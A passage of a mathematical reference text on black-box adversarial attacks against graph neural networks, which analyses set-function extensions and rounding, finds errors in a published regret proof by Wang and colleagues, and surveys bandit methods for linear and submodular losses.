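The loss |s − ½| is convex, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It is 0 at the relaxed optimum, s = ½, but both binary choices have a loss of ½. After T queries, every method that chooses only zeros and ones therefore has a regret of T/2 against the relaxed optimum and zero regret against the best binary choice. The bound C_L√N/2 is exact here, since it also equals ½ when C_L = 1 and N = 1.

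The linear term thus comes from the comparison with x*, which no binary method can match. A proof that bounds the binary regret through the relaxed optimum must add the gap between x* and the best binary choice in every round, unless an assumption closes that gap.

Lesage-Landry and colleagues acknowledge that their rounding error grows linearly, but they also give a bound that they call sublinear. Their method restarts after a limited number of rounds, and the bound contains a constant times τ^ε, where τ is the total number of rounds and ε is less than 1 but depends on τ. With a restart every 100 rounds, τ^ε equals τ/10, so the average per round never falls. That is τ^(3/4) after 10,000 rounds and τ^(7/8) after 100 million. Longer restart periods do not help, because they require a larger constant. A later paper, *Online Dynamic Submodular Optimization* (Lesage-Landry and Pallage, 2023),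 states that the earlier analysis does not hold asymptotically.

A method with a bad bound can still perform well. In a simulation with 1,000 air conditioners, coin flips changed the total power consumption by only 1.3% on average, because the errors of many small choices largely cancel in a total. Errors cancel much less in an attack with five links. When the weight is spread thinly over many links, the number of links drawn has a standard deviation of about 2.2.

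### Four ways to extend the loss

The loss at binary points does not determine the loss at fractional points. An extension of L is any function on the cube [0,1]^N that agrees with L at the binary points. So far the attacker has used the network's own formula, but she can choose another extension. Ideally, it would be convex and easy to query, and its minimum over the cube would equal the binary minimum.

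For the two-link loss, four common choices look like this:

| Extension | Formula | Value at (½, ½) | Minimum over the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own formula | \|0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5\| − 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Multilinear extension | 0.45 − 0.4x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.8x₁x₂ | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Convex closure | 0.05 + 0.4 \|x₁ + x₂ − 1\| | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lovász extension | 0.45 − 0.4 \|x₁ − x₂\| | 0.45 | 0.05 |

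**The network's own formula** takes one query to evaluate if the model accepts weighted links. In this example it is convex, but its minimum is too low. For trained networks it is usually not convex. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found cases where flipping a link raised the loss even though the gradient indicated that it would fall. Their genetic search works directly on whole links and reduced accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. They attribute part of this improvement to better exploration, so avoiding the relaxation may not explain all of it.

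The other three extensions avoid the rounding loss by definition. Each assigns to x the average loss of a random binary vector with mean x, and they differ only in that vector's distribution. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so the minimum over the cube equals the binary minimum. *Neural Set Function Extensions* (2022) proves this for a general class of such extensions.

**The multilinear extension** averages the loss over independent coin flips, one for each binary choice. At (½, ½) it gives 0.25, the average over all four inputs. Computing it exactly can require all 2^N losses, but one draw and one query give an unbiased estimate. For a margin loss, about 740 draws are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

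This extension is convex only when the loss is a constant plus a separate contribution from each link. It is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so any curvature comes from products such as x₁x₂, which curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In the example, the value is 0.05 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but rises to 0.25 halfway between them. The gradient at (½, ½) is zero, so a descent method that started there would not move, even though the loss is lower at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

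**The convex closure** uses whichever distribution gives the lowest average loss. For (½, ½), it picks exactly one link, each half the time, which gives 0.05. It is the highest convex function that never exceeds the loss at the binary points, and Dughmi compares it to a blanket pulled taut underneath those values.

The convex closure is convex for every loss, but evaluating it means finding the best distribution by solving a linear program with one unknown for each binary vector, or about 10⁸¹⁵ unknowns for N = 2,708. Some losses have enough structure to avoid this, but *Polyhedral aspects of Submodularity, Convexity and Concavity* (2015) notes that evaluating the closure can be NP-hard. In a simple example from Dughmi's survey, the nodes of a graph are split into two groups, and the loss is minus the number of links between the groups. This loss is easy to compute for any given split, but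 evaluating its convex closure is NP-hard.

**The Lovász extension** draws a single threshold p uniformly between 0 and 1 and changes every link with x_u ≥ p. At (½, ½), it changes either both links or neither, so the value is 0.45. At (0.7, 0.2), it changes both links with probability 0.2, only the first with probability 0.5 and neither with probability 0.3, so the value is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.25.

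As the threshold falls, the chosen set can only grow, so at most N + 1 sets can occur. The attacker can compute the exact value with N + 1 queries, or 2,709 on Cora, and a single query again gives an unbiased estimate. Lesage-Landry and Pallage used threshold rounding in their later method, and its expected regret bound has no linear rounding term. However, their paper's description of the two rounding rules has the properties swapped. Both rules preserve the average of s, but only threshold rounding makes the average loss equal the Lovász extension. The extension is convex only if the loss is submodular. The two-link loss is not submodular, since the extension's value rises from 0.05 at (1, 0) to 0.45 at (½, ½).

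| Extension | Cost of a value | Convex | Minimum equals the binary minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own formula | one query, if the model accepts weighted links | usually not | not always |
| Multilinear extension | one query for an unbiased estimate, up to 2^N for the exact value | only if each link contributes separately | yes |
| Convex closure | NP-hard for some losses | yes | yes |
| Lovász extension | one query for an unbiased estimate, N + 1 for the exact value | only if the loss is submodular | yes |

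The last column assumes the attacker may change any number of links. If there is a budget, the random vectors behind the multilinear and Lovász extensions may select more links than it allows. Suppose B = 1 and the loss is −1 when both links are selected and 0 otherwise. The point (½, ½) meets the budget on average. At that point the multilinear extension is −0.25 and the Lovász extension is −0.5, although no permitted vector has a loss below 0. The convex closure avoids this problem if it uses only distributions over permitted vectors.

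The thinly spread weights from before are an extreme case for the threshold rule. If all 2,708 entries equal 5/2,708, the rule has about a 0.2% chance of changing every link and otherwise changes none, though it still changes five links on average.

### Why no extension can always have all three properties

Suppose a general recipe could turn every easily computed loss into an extension with all three properties. Standard convex optimisation methods can minimise a convex function on the cube, to any fixed accuracy, in polynomial time using only its values. We could apply the recipe to the network that checks a 3-SAT formula.

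1. The network's lowest margin loss over binary inputs is −0.24 if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 0.24 if it is not.
2. The extension has the same minimum over the cube.
3. Because the extension is convex and cheap to evaluate, an algorithm can compute this minimum to within 0.1 in polynomial time.
4. The sign of the result reveals whether the formula is satisfiable.

The recipe would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. The convex closure always has the second and third properties, so if P ≠ NP, it cannot always be computed in polynomial time.

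A relaxation can also mislead badly on the formula-checking network. The network counts false clauses by summing one unit ReLU(1 − t) per clause, where t is the number of true literals in the clause. This sum is convex and easy to compute at fractional inputs. If every variable is ½, each literal is also ½, so a clause with three literals has t = 1.5 and its unit outputs 0. The relaxed count is therefore zero for every formula whose clauses all have three literals, and a relaxed attack would appear to succeed even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

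For an attacker who has only query answers, the obstacle does not depend on P ≠ NP. If she could compute a convex extension with the right minimum from a polynomial number of queries, she could distinguish a loss that is lower on one hidden set from a constant loss, which can take up to 2^N queries. Submodularity removes this obstacle when there is no budget, because the Lovász extension of a submodular loss is convex, has the right minimum, and can be computed from a polynomial number of queries.

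## Checking a published guarantee for graph attacks

Rounding normally adds a fixed amount of loss to every query, so regret measured against the relaxed optimum grows linearly. Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim a sublinear bound for an attack that relaxes the link choices, searches, and rounds the result. Their theorem bounds the regret after T queries at order √N · T^(3/4) if the loss is convex. They say earlier black-box attacks on graph structure had no such guarantee.

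Wang and colleagues presented the attack at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2022. The published abstract gives the same bound as the preprint, and there appears to be no erratum or published criticism of the proof. The checks below are this reference's own, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

### The attack and its reported success

The method is bandit gradient descent, except that the attacker rounds each point before she queries it. She draws a direction u and computes x = y + δu as before, where y is the centre of her search. She then sets the B largest entries of x to one and the rest to zero, which gives a perturbation vector s. She queries the model at a ⊕ s and uses the margin loss there in the one-point gradient estimate. The descent step and the projection onto (1 − α)S stay the same.

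The attack returns the rounded vector from the last round. To attack a model that classifies whole graphs, the attacker flattens the graph's entire adjacency matrix into one vector and proceeds in the same way.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets. Three were the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer (3,327 papers) and Pubmed (19,717 papers), where the victims were the graph convolutional network and SGC, a simplified version of it. The other two were made from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, by turning each image into a graph whose nodes are patches of similar pixels. The victim for these was GIN, a network that classifies whole graphs. In each case the targets were 100 nodes or graphs that the victim classified correctly, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

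With 50 queries, the new attack succeeded on more than 80% of targets in the citation graphs, and in some cases on more than 90%. The best competing method, the reinforcement-learning attack of Dai and colleagues, reached at most 80%. On the image graphs, the new attack succeeded on 60% of targets and the reinforcement-learning attack on less than 53%. The reinforcement-learning attack needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to reach a similar success rate.

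Another baseline, ZOO, estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, which takes 2N queries. For a target in Cora, that is 5,416 queries, so a budget of 50 is too small for even one full estimate. The last baseline changes links at random.

### How the proof is meant to work

The proof starts by replacing the best binary vector with the relaxed optimum x*, whose loss is at least as low. It then bounds the regret against x* by a sum of four terms. As before, R and r are the radii of the balls outside and inside S. (Wang and colleagues write R₂ and R₁.)

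| Source of regret | Bound over T queries |
|---|---|
| Descent on the smoothed loss | RN√T/δ |
| Smoothing | 3δC_L T |
| Shrinking the set | 2αT |
| Rounding | C_L N^(3/4) √(1 + η/δ) · T |

The first three terms come from the standard analysis of bandit gradient descent. Only the fourth is specific to binary inputs, so the claim depends on making it sublinear.

To derive it, Wang and colleagues first show that coin-flip rounding changes the loss by at most C_L√(x_1 + … + x_N) on average. They could have stopped there, since the entries add up to at most five in the running example, which limits the average change to about 2.2 C_L per query. Instead, they replace the sum of the entries with √N times the length of x, then bound that length by the length of the previous centre plus the length of the last step. This makes the bound much larger but introduces the step size η.

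They then choose

η = Rδ/(N√T) − δ.

With this choice, 1 + η/δ equals R/(N√T), which shrinks as T grows. The rounding term becomes C_L√R · N^(1/4) · T^(3/4), and the sum of all four terms is of order √N · T^(3/4) for suitable δ and α.

### The step size is negative

The first part of η, Rδ/(N√T), is the usual step size for gradient descent. Subtracting δ makes η negative unless R is greater than N√T. For Cora with 50 queries,

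N√T = 2,708 × √50 ≈ 19,148.

But every relaxed vector in S has length at most √5 ≈ 2.24, because its entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 5. With R = √5, the step size is about −0.9999 δ.

A negative step size η moves the centre towards a higher loss. It also invalidates the bound on the descent term. The proof uses a lemma from Flaxman and colleagues that requires η > 0, because their argument divides an inequality by 2η. Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so it no longer bounds the regret from above.

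The rounding term fails as well. The length of a step is |η| times the length of the gradient estimate, so the factor in the table should be √(1 + |η|/δ). This factor is at least 1 whatever the sign of η, so the rounding term is at least C_L N^(3/4) T. For Cora, N^(3/4) is about 375, and the example losses imply that C_L is at least 0.24, so the bound is at least 90 per query. But a margin loss between −1 and 1 cannot produce regret above 2 per query.

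Choosing a larger R, such as 20,000, does not repair the proof. The choice is valid, because a set that lies within a ball of radius √5 also lies within any larger ball. But if R is greater than N√T, the descent term RN√T/δ is greater than N²T/δ, which grows linearly in T for any fixed δ. If δ grows with T instead, the smoothing term grows faster than T.

The loss |s − ½| from the discussion of rounding confirms that the chain of inequalities cannot be right. It has N = 1 and C_L = 1. If we place the origin at ½, both r and R are ½, and the final formula of Wang and colleagues bounds the regret by

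(2√(3R(C_L r + 1)/r) + C_L√R) · T^(3/4) ≈ 4.95 · T^(3/4).

At T = 10,000, the bound is 4,950. Against the relaxed optimum, any method that plays only zeros and ones has a regret of T/2, which is already 5,000 at this T and grows faster than the bound. The regret against the best binary choice is zero, so the example refutes the proof but not the theorem.

### Where the algorithm and the analysis differ

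The proof also makes a smaller error in assuming that a ball of radius r around the origin fits inside S. The entries of a relaxed vector cannot be negative, so the origin is a corner of S and no such ball exists. Moving the origin to the middle of S repairs this, but r is then tiny and shrinks as the graph grows. The "constant" in the theorem contains 1/√r, so even the first three terms grow in proportion to N for a fixed budget, whereas Wang and colleagues had cited the factor √N as evidence that their attack scales to large graphs.

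The rounding rule causes more trouble. The analysis relies on coin flips, which preserve the average of each entry, but the algorithm instead keeps the B largest entries, which does not. This is easy to repair for the rounding term alone, because keeping the B largest entries also changes the loss by no more than C_L√B. But the rule also makes the attacker change exactly B links every time, even when changing fewer would be better.

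This gives a direct counterexample to the theorem for the algorithm as printed. Take ten possible links, a budget of five, and the loss

L(s) = 0.2 − 0.3 s_1 + 0.1 (s_2 + … + s_10).

Changing the first link helps the attacker, but changing any other link hurts her, as might happen if the other links lead to papers of the target's own class. Changing only the first link gives a loss of −0.1, so the attack succeeds. Changing any set of five links gives a loss of at least 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.3. The algorithm therefore never succeeds, and its regret is at least 0.4 per query however long it runs. The loss is linear and therefore convex, and its Lipschitz constant is only 0.42. An attacker could avoid this particular failure by also testing smaller sets.

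The attacker would still have a problem with the gradient estimate. In the analysis, the estimate uses the loss at the fractional point y + δu, but the algorithm computes the loss at the rounded point because the model accepts only whole links. Suppose the fifth and sixth largest entries of y are 0.30 and 0.20. With δ = 10^(−6), adding δu cannot change their order, so the attacker queries the same five links whichever direction she draws. The loss is then the same for u and −u, so the estimates for the two directions cancel, and the average estimate is zero and contains no information about the slope.

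Independent coin flips would restore some information, since the average loss would then be the multilinear extension and the one-point estimate would follow the slope of a smoothed version of it. The regret analysis would still not apply, because the multilinear extension is usually not convex even when the network's own formula is.

Wang and colleagues also misread the rate. They write that their attack converges at 1/T^(3/4), which is faster than the 1/√T they quote for ZOO. But a total regret of T^(3/4) means an average regret of 1/T^(1/4) per query, so their rate would be slower than ZOO's even if the proof were correct.

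### A test from discrepancy theory

The theorem as stated covers every convex Lipschitz loss. A result from complexity theory makes it very unlikely that all of these errors can be repaired at that level of generality, even with a different rounding rule and a more careful proof.

The discrepancy problem is to colour N items red or blue so that each of several given sets contains about as many red items as blue ones. The imbalance of a set is the difference between the two numbers, and the discrepancy is the largest imbalance under the best colouring. For example, with four items and the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 3}, colouring items 1 and 4 red and the others blue balances all three sets, so the discrepancy is 0. If we add the set {1, 4}, no colouring balances all four sets, and the discrepancy is 2.

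Charikar, Newman and Nikolov prove in *Tight Hardness Results for Minimizing Discrepancy* that, even when the number of sets is at most proportional to N, it is NP-hard to tell systems with discrepancy 0 from systems with discrepancy at least c√N, for some constant c > 0. A much larger gap could not be hard to detect, because a known efficient algorithm always finds a colouring whose largest imbalance is of order √N.

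The reduction by Charikar and colleagues starts from groups of four items, each of which should contain two red and two blue items. It was already known to be NP-hard to tell whether some colouring splits every group evenly or every colouring leaves at least a fixed fraction of the groups uneven. Charikar and colleagues merge the groups into larger sets, using the rows of a Hadamard matrix (a square matrix of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows) to choose the groups in each set. If every group is even, so is every larger set. If many groups are uneven, the perpendicular rows prevent the errors from cancelling in all the larger sets at once, so at least one has an imbalance of order √N. Before merging, they sort the groups into a fixed number of classes in which no two groups share an item, so that no item appears twice in a larger set.

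We can turn any discrepancy problem into a loss for the attack. Let the target start with no links, let s_u = 1 mean that item u is red, and set B = N so that the attacker may choose any colouring. The loss is

L(s) = (largest imbalance of any set)/N.

For a given set, the imbalance is the absolute value of a sum of terms 2s_u − 1. The largest of several such absolute values is convex, so L is convex. L also lies between 0 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2/√N. L therefore meets the theorem's conditions once we move the origin to the middle of the cube.

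Suppose the theorem were true. The radii are now r = ½ and R = √N/2, and the printed formula bounds the average regret by a constant times N^(3/4)/T^(1/4). If the discrepancy is 0, the best loss is 0, so the average loss has the same bound. After a number of queries proportional to N⁵, the expected average loss is below c/(2√N). With probability at least one half, the attacker has then found a colouring whose loss is below c/√N, so its largest imbalance is below c√N. If the discrepancy is at least c√N, no such colouring exists, so the attack would distinguish the two cases.

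It would also do so quickly. A computer can work out L for any colouring in polynomial time, so it can answer the attacker's queries itself, and Wang and colleagues put the time for each round at order N. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm, which would be nearly as surprising as P = NP. Unless every problem in NP does have such an algorithm, no polynomial-time attack can have the claimed guarantee, whichever way it rounds.

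Making the loss smoother does not avoid this problem. Charikar and colleagues prove a similar result for the sum of squared imbalances, which is either 0 or at least of order N². Dividing this sum by N² times the number of sets gives a convex quadratic loss between 0 and 1, and the same argument applies with a different power of N.

The regret bound of Flaxman and colleagues is consistent with all of this, because their method can choose fractional points. Setting every entry to ½ makes every imbalance zero, so the relaxed problem is trivial for every set system, and the only difficulty is in rounding the entries to 0 or 1. The smallest case has one item and one set, and its imbalance is the loss |s − ½|, apart from a factor of 2.

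### What the printed settings do

An attack can work well without a valid regret bound, so the success rates need a separate explanation. For the citation graphs, Wang and colleagues report a step size of η = 10^(−4), with δ = 10^(−6) and α = 0.7. This step size is positive, unlike the one in the proof, and about 860,000 times as large as the usual one, Rδ/(N√T).

In each round, the attacker moves the centre by −ηN/δ times the loss times u. On Cora, the multiplier is

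ηN/δ = 10^(−4) × 2,708 / 10^(−6) = 270,800.

A random direction in 2,708 dimensions has entries of about 1/√2,708 ≈ 0.019 in size. With a loss of 0.41, a typical entry of the centre therefore moves up or down by about 2,100. No entry was larger than 0.3 before the move.

The projection then brings the centre back into (1 − α)S, where each entry is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 1.5. Subtracting the same number from every entry and cutting the results off at 0 and 0.3 gives the nearest point. After such a large move, the biggest entries are typically between 6,000 and 8,000, and the fifth largest is about a hundred larger than the sixth. The nearest point therefore has 0.3 in the positions of the five largest entries and 0 everywhere else, and those five positions become the next query.

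The old centre has almost no influence on which five links the attack selects, and the loss affects the choice only through its sign. If the loss is positive, the attack selects the links with the lowest entries of u, and if it is negative, those with the highest. Since u is random, both rules select five links uniformly at random. As printed, the attack therefore appears to try a new random set of links in nearly every round, unless the loss is within about 0.001 of zero.

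An important exception occurs when κ = 0. Wang and colleagues cut the loss off at −κ, so every successful set then has a loss of exactly zero. The gradient estimate is also zero, so the centre stays where it is and the attacker keeps the successful set until the end. In this case, the printed algorithm is a random search that stops at its first success. With a larger κ, it would usually move away from a successful set, and the vector from the last round would be another random draw.

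The settings for the image graphs, η = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−3), lead to the same behaviour. The adjacency matrix of a graph with 71 nodes has 71² = 5,041 entries, so the multiplier is about 504,000.

Random search can be effective with only 50 tries. If a fraction p of all permitted sets would fool the model, the chance that at least one of T random sets does so is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

| Share of sets that succeed | Chance with 10 tries | Chance with 50 tries |
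|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |

If 3% of sets work for every target, random search succeeds 78% of the time, close to the reported results on citation graphs. A share just below 2% would give the 60% reported on image graphs. If the share varies between targets, the average must be higher to reach the same success rate. For example, if 6% of sets work for half the targets and none work for the other half, the average is still 3%, but random search succeeds only 48% of the time.

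A share of a few per cent is plausible for Cora, but it would have to be measured. Fewer than 1% of random five-link sets include one of the target's existing links, so nearly all of them add five new neighbours. The average paper has only about four links, so the new neighbours would outnumber the existing ones, and many would belong to other classes. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, the naive baseline flipped 13% of Cora targets with a single link. It chose links by degree and features, which should work better than choosing at random. But the 50 targets in each experiment included the ten with the most links and the ten that the network classified most confidently, which should be harder to flip. Wang and colleagues drew their targets at random from the correctly classified papers, and in a sparse graph most of those have few links.

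The paper's sensitivity tests also fit this reading. They varied δ from 10^(−6) to 10^(−2) with η fixed, which reduces the multiplier on Cora from 270,800 to 27. If the answers were guiding the search, making the attacker respond to them 10,000 times less strongly should greatly affect the success rate, but it changed by no more than 10%. Success also increased with α, which the paper attributes to a larger α enlarging the set onto which the attacker projects. But under the paper's formula, (1 − α)S, a larger α makes that set smaller.

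The main evidence against this reading is that the attack did much better than the random baseline, since two random searches with the same 50 tries should perform equally well. But Wang and colleagues describe the baseline only as changing links between random pairs of nodes. If the pairs could come from anywhere in Cora, the chance that at least one of five involved the target would be about 0.4%, and most of the changes would be wasted. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that their genetic search improved noticeably when they required every new random change to involve a node under attack. A fair baseline would draw 50 random sets from the target's own possible links and stop at the first success.

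The program that Wang and colleagues released may also differ from their printed description, for instance by leaving out the factor N/δ, and the answers to its queries could then affect the search after all. A tester can check this by running the program once unchanged and once with every positive loss replaced by 0.41, so that the loss shows only whether the attack has succeeded. If the two success rates are the same, the attack is a random search.

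## Losses for which low regret can be proved

Low regret can be proved for three classes of loss on binary vectors. In these classes, the effect of one change either does not depend on the other changes or depends on them in a known direction. A polynomial-time attack is very unlikely to achieve low regret for the broader class of all convex Lipschitz losses.

### Linear losses

A loss is linear if each change adds a fixed amount to it, whatever else the attacker changes:

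L(s) = L(0) + g_1 s_1 + … + g_N s_N.

If the model is fixed, the attacker can learn the whole loss from N + 1 queries and then sort the links. No query adds more than 2 to the regret, so on Cora the total is at most 2 × 2,709 = 5,418, however long the attack runs.

The attacker needs a combinatorial linear bandit method if the values g_u vary between rounds or the answers are noisy. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) gives the example of a company that hires subcontractors every quarter without knowing their prices in advance. With bandit feedback, the company sees only the total bill. If the bill also lists the price of each subcontractor it hired, the feedback is called semi-bandit.

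An itemised bill makes prices easy to estimate. If the company hires a subcontractor with probability 0.2 and pays 0.06, it records 0.06/0.2 = 0.30 for that quarter, and zero for quarters in which it does not hire that subcontractor. If the price is constant, the records average 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, which is the true price. With a combined bill, the company can learn a single price only by comparing the bills for different selections.

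Suppose the total loss lies between 0 and 1, and each of the B chosen items contributes at most 1/B. The best possible regret with itemised feedback is of order √(NT/B). With feedback on the total only, the survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describes a method with regret of order √(NT log K), where K is the number of permitted sets. Since log K is roughly B log(N/B), this regret is larger by a factor of about B√(log(N/B)), which is 12 on Cora, ignoring constants. The method also keeps a weight for every permitted set, which is impractical on Cora because there are 1.2 × 10¹⁵ sets.

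A classifier's answer reflects the combined effect of all the attacker's changes. After changing five links, the attacker receives one margin, which doesn't show how much each link contributed.

### Changes that reinforce each other

Write L(S) for the loss after the attacker changes the links in S. The loss is submodular if

L(S + u) − L(S) ≥ L(S′ + u) − L(S′)

whenever S′ contains all of S but not u. In other words, a change lowers the loss more, or raises it less, when the attacker has already made other changes. Suppose the loss is 0.41 at first, 0.30 after either of two changes and 0.07 after both. The first change lowers it by 0.11 and the second by 0.23, so the changes reinforce each other and the loss is submodular.

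*Online Submodular Minimization* (Hazan and Kale, 2012) gives an efficient bandit method for submodular losses. The method runs gradient descent on the Lovász extension, which is convex when the loss is submodular, but queries the loss only at whole sets. The attacker keeps a fractional point x and repeats four steps.

1. She sorts the links by their entries in x, largest first. Changing none of them, the first, the first two and so on gives a chain of N + 1 sets.
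2. She picks one set from the chain at random. Its probability is (1 − δ) times its weight in the Lovász extension, plus δ/(N + 1) for exploration.
3. She queries that set. The slope for a link is the loss of the first set that includes it minus the loss of the set before, so most losses help to determine two slopes. She flips a coin to choose which one to update, and scales the loss up to compensate for the coin and for the set's probability.
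4. She takes a descent step and cuts every entry off at 0 and 1.

In the example, let x = (0.7, 0.2) and δ = 0.3. The chain consists of no links, the first link, and both links, with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The attacker picks them with probabilities 0.31, 0.45 and 0.24. If she picks the first link alone, she gets a loss of 0.30 and computes 2 × 0.30/0.45 ≈ 1.33. The coin then determines whether she uses 1.33 as the slope for the first link or −1.33 as the slope for the second. A single estimate is very noisy, but the estimates average to the correct slopes, −0.11 and −0.23.

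For losses between −1 and 1, the expected regret is at most 6N · T^(2/3). The proof sets δ = N/T^(1/3). Since δ is a probability, T must be at least N³, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ on Cora.

Hazan and Kale left open whether an efficient method could achieve √T regret. Lattimore points out that any method for bandit convex optimisation on the cube also solves this problem, because a random threshold turns a fractional point into a set with the right average loss. *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) uses this to obtain regret that is, up to logarithmic factors, of order N^(7/2) √T if the loss may change every round and N^(3/2) √T if the answers vary randomly around a fixed loss. An attack on a fixed model belongs to the second case, but there the newer bound is lower than N · T^(2/3) only when T exceeds N³. The method is also hard to tune, because the step sizes that the theory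 justifies make it slow and larger ones can make it fail catastrophically.

If the model changes during the attack, the best set may change too. In *Bandit Online Submodular Minimisation Using Zeroth-Order Oracles*, Farzin, Braun and Shames (2026) proved the first bandit regret bounds against a moving best set. Their method applies the same random threshold to the current point and a slightly shifted copy, then compares the losses of the two resulting sets. In simulations, it did about as well as Hazan and Kale's method when the best set stayed the same, and its advantage grew as the best set moved more often.

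### What a budget does to submodular minimisation

None of these bounds accounts for a budget on the number of links the attacker flips. The chain in Hazan and Kale's method always includes the set of all N links, and the attacker must sometimes query it. On Cora, that means flipping the target's link to every other paper.

Forbidding queries that exceed the budget can make the problem hopeless. Suppose the loss is −0.11 for every set that contains five particular links, and 0.41 for every other set. This loss is submodular, because each of the five links lowers it only if the other four are already there. Without a budget, the attacker can change every link and succeed with her first query. With a budget of five, the only permitted set that works is those five links, so she must again search for one hidden set.

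A tester who owns the model can get around this by querying sets over the budget, as long as the final set doesn't exceed it. In this example, she starts with all 2,708 links changed and undoes the changes one at a time, restoring a change whenever undoing it raises the loss. After 2,709 queries, only the five links are still changed.

Unrestricted queries do not always help. Suppose the loss falls by a fixed amount for every pair of changed links whose papers cite each other. This loss is submodular too, and anyone with the citation graph can compute it. Its minimum under a budget of B shows whether some B papers all cite one another. This is the clique problem, which is NP-hard if B can grow with the graph. Jegelka and Bilmes, in *Online Submodular Minimization for Combinatorial Structures*, studied other restrictions, such as requiring the chosen links to form a tree or a cut. They also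 found these problems much harder than with linear losses, and used approximate solutions.

### Changes with diminishing returns

A budget adds less difficulty when changes overlap instead of reinforcing each other. The damage of a set of changes S, which the attacker wants to maximise, is the amount by which S lowers the loss, D(S) = L(∅) − L(S), where ∅ is the empty set. Damage is submodular if making other changes first never increases the damage a change adds, and monotone if an extra change never reduces the total damage. Because of the minus sign, the damage is submodular when the loss is supermodular, and both are submodular only when the loss is linear. Descriptions of an attack as "submodular" should therefore specify whether the term refers to the damage or the loss.

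The greedy method starts with no changes and repeatedly adds the link that increases the damage most. For monotone submodular damage, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible damage. At any stage, adding all B links of the best set would close the gap to the optimum, so by diminishing returns, adding at least one of them would close at least 1/B of the gap. The link the method picks closes at least as much, so after B steps at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e. For B = 5 this is 0.328, so the greedy method achieves at least 67% of the best damage.

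Suppose link a alone does 0.30 of damage, and links b and c do 0.28 each. The effects of b and c do not overlap, so together they do 0.56, but a paired with either one does only 0.44. With a budget of two links, the greedy method takes a first and ends at 0.44, or 79% of the damage done by the best pair. If the loss starts at 0.50, the greedy method lowers it to 0.06 and the attack fails, while b and c would lower it to −0.06.

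The same can happen in the running example, where the best five links lower the loss from 0.41 to −0.11. The 67% guarantee covers 0.35 of this 0.52 drop, which leaves a loss of 0.06. This guarantee ensures success only if the best five links lower the loss to about −0.20 or below. On Cora, greedy takes 13,531 queries, one for the unchanged input and one for each candidate at each of the five steps.

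### Regret against a fraction of the best

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (Tajdini, Jain and Jamieson, 2023) cites Feige's 1998 proof that guaranteeing any fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. This also limits bandit methods because, as with the discrepancy problem, a computer could answer the learner's queries itself. A polynomial-time learner with low regret against the true optimum would therefore solve the offline problem approximately. With regret of at most √(NT), it would find a set within ε of the optimum in N/ε² rounds, or 27 million rounds for N = 2,708 and ε = 0.01.

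*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) states this as a general rule, so if the offline problem has no polynomial-time approximation scheme, no such learner can exist. Kakade and colleagues therefore compare the learner with a multiple of the best cost, where the multiple is what an efficient offline algorithm can achieve. For damage, the corresponding measure is the approximate regret

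(1 − 1/e) × T × D(S*) − (D(S(1)) + … + D(S(T))),

where S* is the best permitted set and S(t) is the set the attacker tries in round t. The fraction should multiply the damage and not the margin loss, because a fraction of the best value makes little sense for a quantity that can be negative.

Approximate regret, the weaker measure, is the right one when even a close approximation is NP-hard. NP-hardness of the exact problem alone does not make it necessary. Knapsack, for example, is NP-hard but easy to approximate, so the argument above does not rule out low regret against its true optimum.

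For linear costs, Kakade and colleagues showed how to turn any offline approximation algorithm into a bandit method whose total approximate regret grows like N · T^(2/3). The method also needs as input a small set of decisions whose costs determine the cost of every other decision, and they proved that such extra input is necessary in general. In an attack with a link budget, the N single links can serve as this set. The method is slow because, according to *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (2017), each round takes on the order of T^(2/3) calls to the offline algorithm, or about 10,000 calls per round in a run of a million rounds.

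### Bandit versions of greedy

Greedy selection requires knowing the gain from each extra link, but a bandit learner receives only the value of the whole set. In 2008, Streeter and Golovin addressed this by running B separate learners, one for each greedy step. In 2022, Nie and colleagues instead tested the candidates repeatedly at each step, then played the best set found from then on. The table gives the leading terms of their bounds and two from 2026, for values between 0 and 1.

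| Method | Values | Approximate regret | With N = 2,708 and B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streeter and Golovin | may change every round | B² N^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 350 T^(2/3) |
| Nie and colleagues | vary randomly around a fixed function | B^(4/3) N^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 120 T^(2/3) |
| Wan and Zhang | may change every round | B^(2/3) N^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 41 T^(2/3) |
| Nikolaou and Terzi | may change every round | B √(NT log(N/B)) | 650 √T |

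The first row follows the literature review in *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (Nikolaou and Terzi, 2026), but Tajdini and colleagues credit Streeter and Golovin with a factor of B instead of B². The third bound, from *Bandit Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (Wan and Zhang, 2026), also covers more complicated restrictions than a budget, such as a rule that allows at most one new link to each research group.

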